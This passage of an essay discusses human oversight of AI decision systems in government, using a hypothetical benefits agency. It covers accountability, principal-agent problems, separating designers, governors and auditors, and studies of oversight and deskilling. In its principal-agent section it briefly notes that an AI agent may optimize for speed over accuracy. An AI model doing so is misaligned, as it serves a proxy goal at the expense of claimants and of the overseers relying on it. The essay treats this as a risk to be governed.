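She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that an agency should wait for its auditors to establish the cause of a failure before it names anyone as responsible.

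A named governor would help in some of these cases. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's software had misclassified her, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the automatic braking that would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. In a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux recalled that the driver had been streaming a television show and ended up taking all the blame. He didn't excuse her, but he asked why anyone would design such a boring job. Somebody at Uber decided to disable the automatic braking and rely on one person watching all day. If whoever made those decisions had signed for them, the public would have known whom to ask.

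But naming someone as responsible doesn't give them control. US aviation rules have long made the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of an aircraft, and Elish argues that this responsibility stayed with the pilot while much of the control moved to software. If the finance ministry refuses to pay for fallback staff, the supplier changes the model without notice, and a minister demands faster decisions, the head of benefits decisions, though more senior, could also become a crumple zone, blamed for results they had little control over.

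Darapaneni and colleagues describe a condition called tracing, which requires that someone can trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood and could influence it. The head meets this condition for the payment limits but not for an undisclosed change to the model. One practical safeguard is to attach the head's rejected requests to the mandate. If the head asked for 40 trained fallback officials and the ministry approved 10, whoever refused the other 30 should answer for the longer queue.

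### Delegation to officials, contractors and AI agents

Economists call this kind of difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent, which can be a person, a company or software. The agent often knows more about the work than the principal does and may have different goals. *New development* (2026), an article on governments' use of AI agents, identifies this problem between people and the AI agents they use, between senior officials and AI-assisted juniors, and between governments and the firms that develop their AI.

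The benefits agency has all three. The AI system may optimize for speed over accuracy, and the supplier wants to be paid. A caseworker may have an AI tool write the reasons for a refusal, so a manager who reads them can't tell whether the caseworker opened the payslips.

Suppose the agency pays the supplier one euro for every claim the system decides without staff. The supplier could earn an extra 2,000 euros a month by adjusting its risk scores so that 2,000 of the 5,000 high-risk claims no longer reach a reviewer. The agency would lose about 98,000 euros, because each of those reviews is worth about 49 euros to it. This could happen without any dishonesty, since the supplier's engineers may believe the old scores were too cautious, and the payment terms give them no reason to check. A flat fee would remove this incentive, and a random audit of the low-risk claims would expose the change.

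The chain gets longer when one AI agent passes part of its task to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that each party answer for everything it agreed to do, including any part it handed on. If a subcontractor's mistake cost the agency money, the agency would claim from its supplier, and the supplier would claim from the subcontractor. The paper also proposes narrowing permissions at each step, so an agent that sends a payslip to a document-reading service would give that service access only to the payslip. This chain of liability would help the agency recover its losses, but it would do less for claimants, who have no contract with anyone in the chain. That is another reason for the agency to compensate them first.

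The agency is itself an agent, with the public as its principal. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers can use secrecy to hide choices that serve their own interests. They propose looking for signs of this in how errors are distributed across types of decision and groups of people. A strong imbalance would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the agency could rebut by justifying the pattern.

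For example, suppose the benefits system makes 1,000 wrongful payments and 1,000 wrongful refusals a month. After a budget cut, somebody changes how it treats incomplete evidence, and the figures become 200 and 1,800. If nobody corrects the refusals, the agency pays out 960,000 euros less each month, but a legislature that saw only the overall error rate would notice no change, because it is still 2%. It makes sense that the presumption is rebuttable, because an agency can have a good reason for an imbalance, such as accepting more wrongful payments to avoid wrongful refusals.

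### Fewer people with discretion

Another objection to governors is political. If 139 caseworkers decide claims, a minister who wants to refuse everyone with a missing payslip needs most of them to cooperate. Some would ask the claimant for the payslip again, and others might warn a member of parliament. If software decides, the government can rewrite a few clauses of the mandate and apply the new rule to 5,000 claims the next working day. Bovens and Zouridis noticed in 2002 that discretion was moving to system designers, and a mandate concentrates it further.

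Schmitz and Bryson give a reason to value the older arrangement. They argue that a bureaucracy must carry out legislation and also provide "stewardship", which includes resilience to bouts of extreme policy. They attribute this resilience to the diversity of officials, including their different moral outlooks.

That diversity also has drawbacks. Officials who can resist a cruel instruction can also obstruct a lawful policy they dislike, and a claimant's result may depend on who handles the claim. Internal warnings don't always work either. Officials received serious questions and advice about whether Robodebt was lawful, but the scheme continued for years.

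Defenders of a written mandate can reply that it is much easier to inspect than the habits of 139 people. Robodebt's income-averaging rule, for example, fits in a sentence. A lawyer who suspects that caseworkers are quietly rejecting late claims might need hundreds of files to prove it. If the mandate includes a rule to reject late claims, a court can read it, a legislature can debate it and an auditor can test it.

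This reply is convincing only if outsiders can see the rules. Agencies and suppliers often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg think regulators shouldn't accept these claims at face value, and they point out that disclosure can be partial. An agency might publish its error rates and main design choices but show more sensitive details only to a court or an auditor. Even with full publication, someone could read every clause of the mandate and still miss the error on part-time earnings.

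The benefits agency could reduce the danger by publishing every version of its mandate and waiting 30 days before any change that makes the system harsher takes effect. Changes in claimants' favour should apply immediately, since waiting 30 days to correct the part-time earnings rule would allow another 500 wrong decisions. The 28 caseworkers who still review every proposed refusal would be the first to notice a harsh new rule, so they need a way to report it to someone outside the head's control.

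### Keeping designer, governor and auditor apart

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) bases six principles on his distrust of overseers, which also address concentrated power: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability through appeals and courts, and transparency. He also distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review or correct it afterwards and can check the first group.

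Laux doesn't prescribe a particular division of jobs, but his principles support separating three of them at the benefits agency:

| Job | What this person controls | What someone else must control |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the software carries out the mandate | The objectives and the audit's test cases |
| Governor | The mandate, referrals and stopping the system | The audit sample and the published error rate |
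| Auditor | The sample and the judgment of what was correct | The mandate and any repairs |

A designer who also set the objectives could choose ones the software already meets. A governor who ran the audit could leave out the embarrassing claims. If auditors repaired the system, they would later be checking their own work.

The auditor's independence also depends on who pays them and how they are protected against retaliation. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) examined audit systems in other industries and identified both as important design choices, along with who selects the auditor, rotation and access to information. Every system it studied that let the audited organisation choose and pay its own auditor also had an accreditation scheme. Laux recommends rotation because auditors who want repeat business may go easy on a client, but he acknowledges that it can reduce expertise, since each new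 auditor has to learn the system. The benefits agency could replace a third of its auditors each year, so that two-thirds always know the work.

Requiring a second person to sign the mandate would protect somewhat against bad motives. It would do less for accuracy. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgment.

Separation also creates a risk that each group will assume another has dealt with a problem. Australian policy staff, for example, assumed that lawyers knew about the automatic cancellations. So the three groups need to share information while keeping their powers separate. Lawyers and auditors can attend design meetings, for instance, as long as the designers can't overrule their findings.

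### Oversight in six German agencies

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) looked at how well existing public bodies could oversee agentic AI. They interviewed six German officials in AI-related roles, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal).

The agencies mostly had solid governance only where the law required it. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or moved beyond a prototype. People generally didn't see governance as a continuing task after approval. Only one interviewee mentioned an AI governance body with formal authority.

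Interviewees often described the relationship between project teams and compliance units as adversarial. Some reported "self-censorship", in which teams reduced a project's scope before the compliance unit saw it. Outside the digital units, staff had few digital skills and heavy workloads, so they saw overseeing an imperfect tool as one more burden.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that one-off approvals by separate units are poorly suited to AI agents. An agent keeps acting after approval, often across several departments, and each action can raise a new question. If one in 1,000 of the benefits agent's 400,000 monthly actions needed advice from the data protection officer, the officer would receive 20 questions every working day. Schmitz and colleagues want operational departments to take on much of the oversight, with some central coordination. Interviewees who had worked in mixed teams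 of project and governance staff reported more successful projects.

They also make three proposals for the tools. Monitoring software should let an agency assign technical checks to one group and checks on the substance of cases to another, since these groups often work in different places. Developers should design the controls with the non-technical officials who will use them. Oversight should also work with old systems and partly manual processes, where no log records everything, by passing cases to a person when automated checks aren't enough.

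The evidence is thin. All six interviewees came from an AI course that the first author coordinated, so they may have been more interested in reform than most officials. The interviews covered the governance of digital projects in general, and the study didn't compare agencies that oversaw AI agents in different ways. It also left out private suppliers, which matter a great deal to a governor.

One-off approval still suits questions whose answers don't change from day to day, such as whether income averaging was lawful. The study's proposal to move oversight into operational departments is also hard to reconcile with Laux's distrust, because those departments have deadlines to meet. The benefits agency could let its caseworkers and managers monitor the system daily while an outside auditor continues to draw the sample and publish the results.

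### How overseers lose their skills

Operational staff can monitor effectively only if they know what a good decision looks like, and a governor needs the same knowledge. Someone who has decided thousands of claims knows that a payslip may include a refund of expenses, or that an employer may record two weeks' wages in the wrong month. Without that experience, a governor might write a clear and lawful rule that produces the wrong result for thousands of people.

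The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because people stay competent by doing the work the AI takes over. The best-known evidence for this comes from medicine.

In late 2021 four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

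In the second period, these doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI and 734 with it, so 47% were still unassisted. If AI caused the fall, that much unassisted practice didn't prevent it.

But AI may not have caused it. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the patients differed in age and sex. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks others probably remain. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

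A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
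|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after the AI period as before it, so they hadn't learned much from the AI either. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

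*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. The medical results justify measuring skills but not yet assuming they will collapse. They also concern a visual task over months, whereas an official might go years without deciding a claim. In government, Patriot officers lost aircraft-tracking skills partly because of automation and partly because they trained mainly against missiles.

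Fewer people at the benefits agency will also learn the work. If caseworkers stay for seven years on average, an agency with 139 of them trains about 20 new ones a year, but an agency with 28 trains only four. Those four will mostly see proposed refusals. In 15 years, the agency will have to choose its head from a much smaller group, or appoint someone who has never decided a claim.

### Manual cases, blind re-decisions and drills

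The simplest remedy is for the people who govern the system to keep deciding some claims themselves. The World Economic Forum article compares this to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot. If the head and nine senior colleagues each spent one day a month on claims, they would decide about 450, which would cost 2,700 euros at caseworkers' rates. Senior officials earn more, but they would be doing work that someone else would otherwise have to do. They should also speak to some claimants, because they can't tell from a file which questions people misunderstood.

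One day a month may not be enough to keep anyone's skills sharp, given that the Polish doctors did nearly half their work without AI. But it should at least let the head notice when the work has changed, for instance when a new type of employment contract starts to appear.

Blind re-decisions, in which an official decides a claim without seeing the system's answer, give officials practice and measure their accuracy. The agency's daily audit already gives each of the 40 fallback officials about 75 a month. After a year, an official who gets 5% of claims wrong will have decided 900, enough to estimate that error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The agency could then see whether someone's skills were declining, which it can't learn from attendance at a training course.

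Random claims contain few difficult errors, so staff also need to practise on claims selected because they contain them. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend training that includes cases known to be wrong. The agency could keep a library of past mistakes, including the part-time earnings claims, and mix them in with ordinary files. It would have to replace the examples regularly, or staff would learn to recognise them instead of the errors.

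Drills prepare people for decisions they rarely make. Once or twice a year, an outside auditor could give the head and duty managers realistic figures from an invented fault and time how long they take to stop the system. A half-day exercise for ten people would cost about 1,400 euros in staff time. It might reveal that nobody knows who can order a pause while the head is on holiday. But it wouldn't teach anyone to recognise a misread payslip, so it can't replace casework.

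These remedies cost little compared with the 480,000 euros a month the agency saves by not reviewing proposed grants. Keeping them in place is harder than paying for them, because managers will be tempted to cancel them in a busy month, when nothing visibly goes wrong as a result. Laux said in the podcast that an organisation can hand an overseer two pages of guidance and consider the requirement met, but it has to test how the person behaves afterwards to find out whether the guidance works. He conceded that such testing is slow and expensive. An agency that already runs blind audits has budgeted for most of that expense.

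### The governor's working conditions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar, says that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Skill covers only the overseer's ability to identify errors, while the other two conditions depend on the powers and resources that come with the job.

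The head needs authority to stop the system without asking a minister or the supplier. That authority won't help much if using it ends the head's career. One of Darapaneni and colleagues' design principles is that staff measured by throughput should be able to override a system without harming their careers. At the benefits agency, a one-day stop delays more than 3,000 claims. If the head's bonus depends on deciding claims within five days, the head loses money by stopping a faulty system and may lose nothing by leaving it running.

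*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that over-reliance on AI comes partly from motivational and organisational factors, which the organisation using the system controls. Better software from the supplier therefore can't compensate for a bad target. The agency could instead judge the head on independently measured errors and on how quickly the agency responds to a fault. These measures could also distort decisions, because a head who feared errors might send too many claims to staff. The agency should therefore publish waiting times as well.

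The time this role needs is easy to overlook because signing a mandate takes a minute. Suppose one system needs 40 hours a month from the head to read the audited errors, go through complaints, decide some claims by hand and consider changes to the mandate. A head with 120 working hours a month could govern three such systems. One who signs for 30 has four hours a month for each and will probably approve whatever the staff put forward.

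Finally, the head needs the supplier's records. Air France's pilots couldn't have known from the cockpit what Airbus knew about its sensors, and a supplier may similarly know about faults that other customers have reported. *Outsider Oversight* found that auditors of AI products have had trouble getting access, unlike auditors in other industries. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should use the contract to require the supplier to disclose known faults within days, give notice before changing the model, and let the agency and its auditors see test results and complete logs. If the supplier won't agree, the head should refuse to sign the mandate, because signing would make the head answerable for faults that only the supplier can see.
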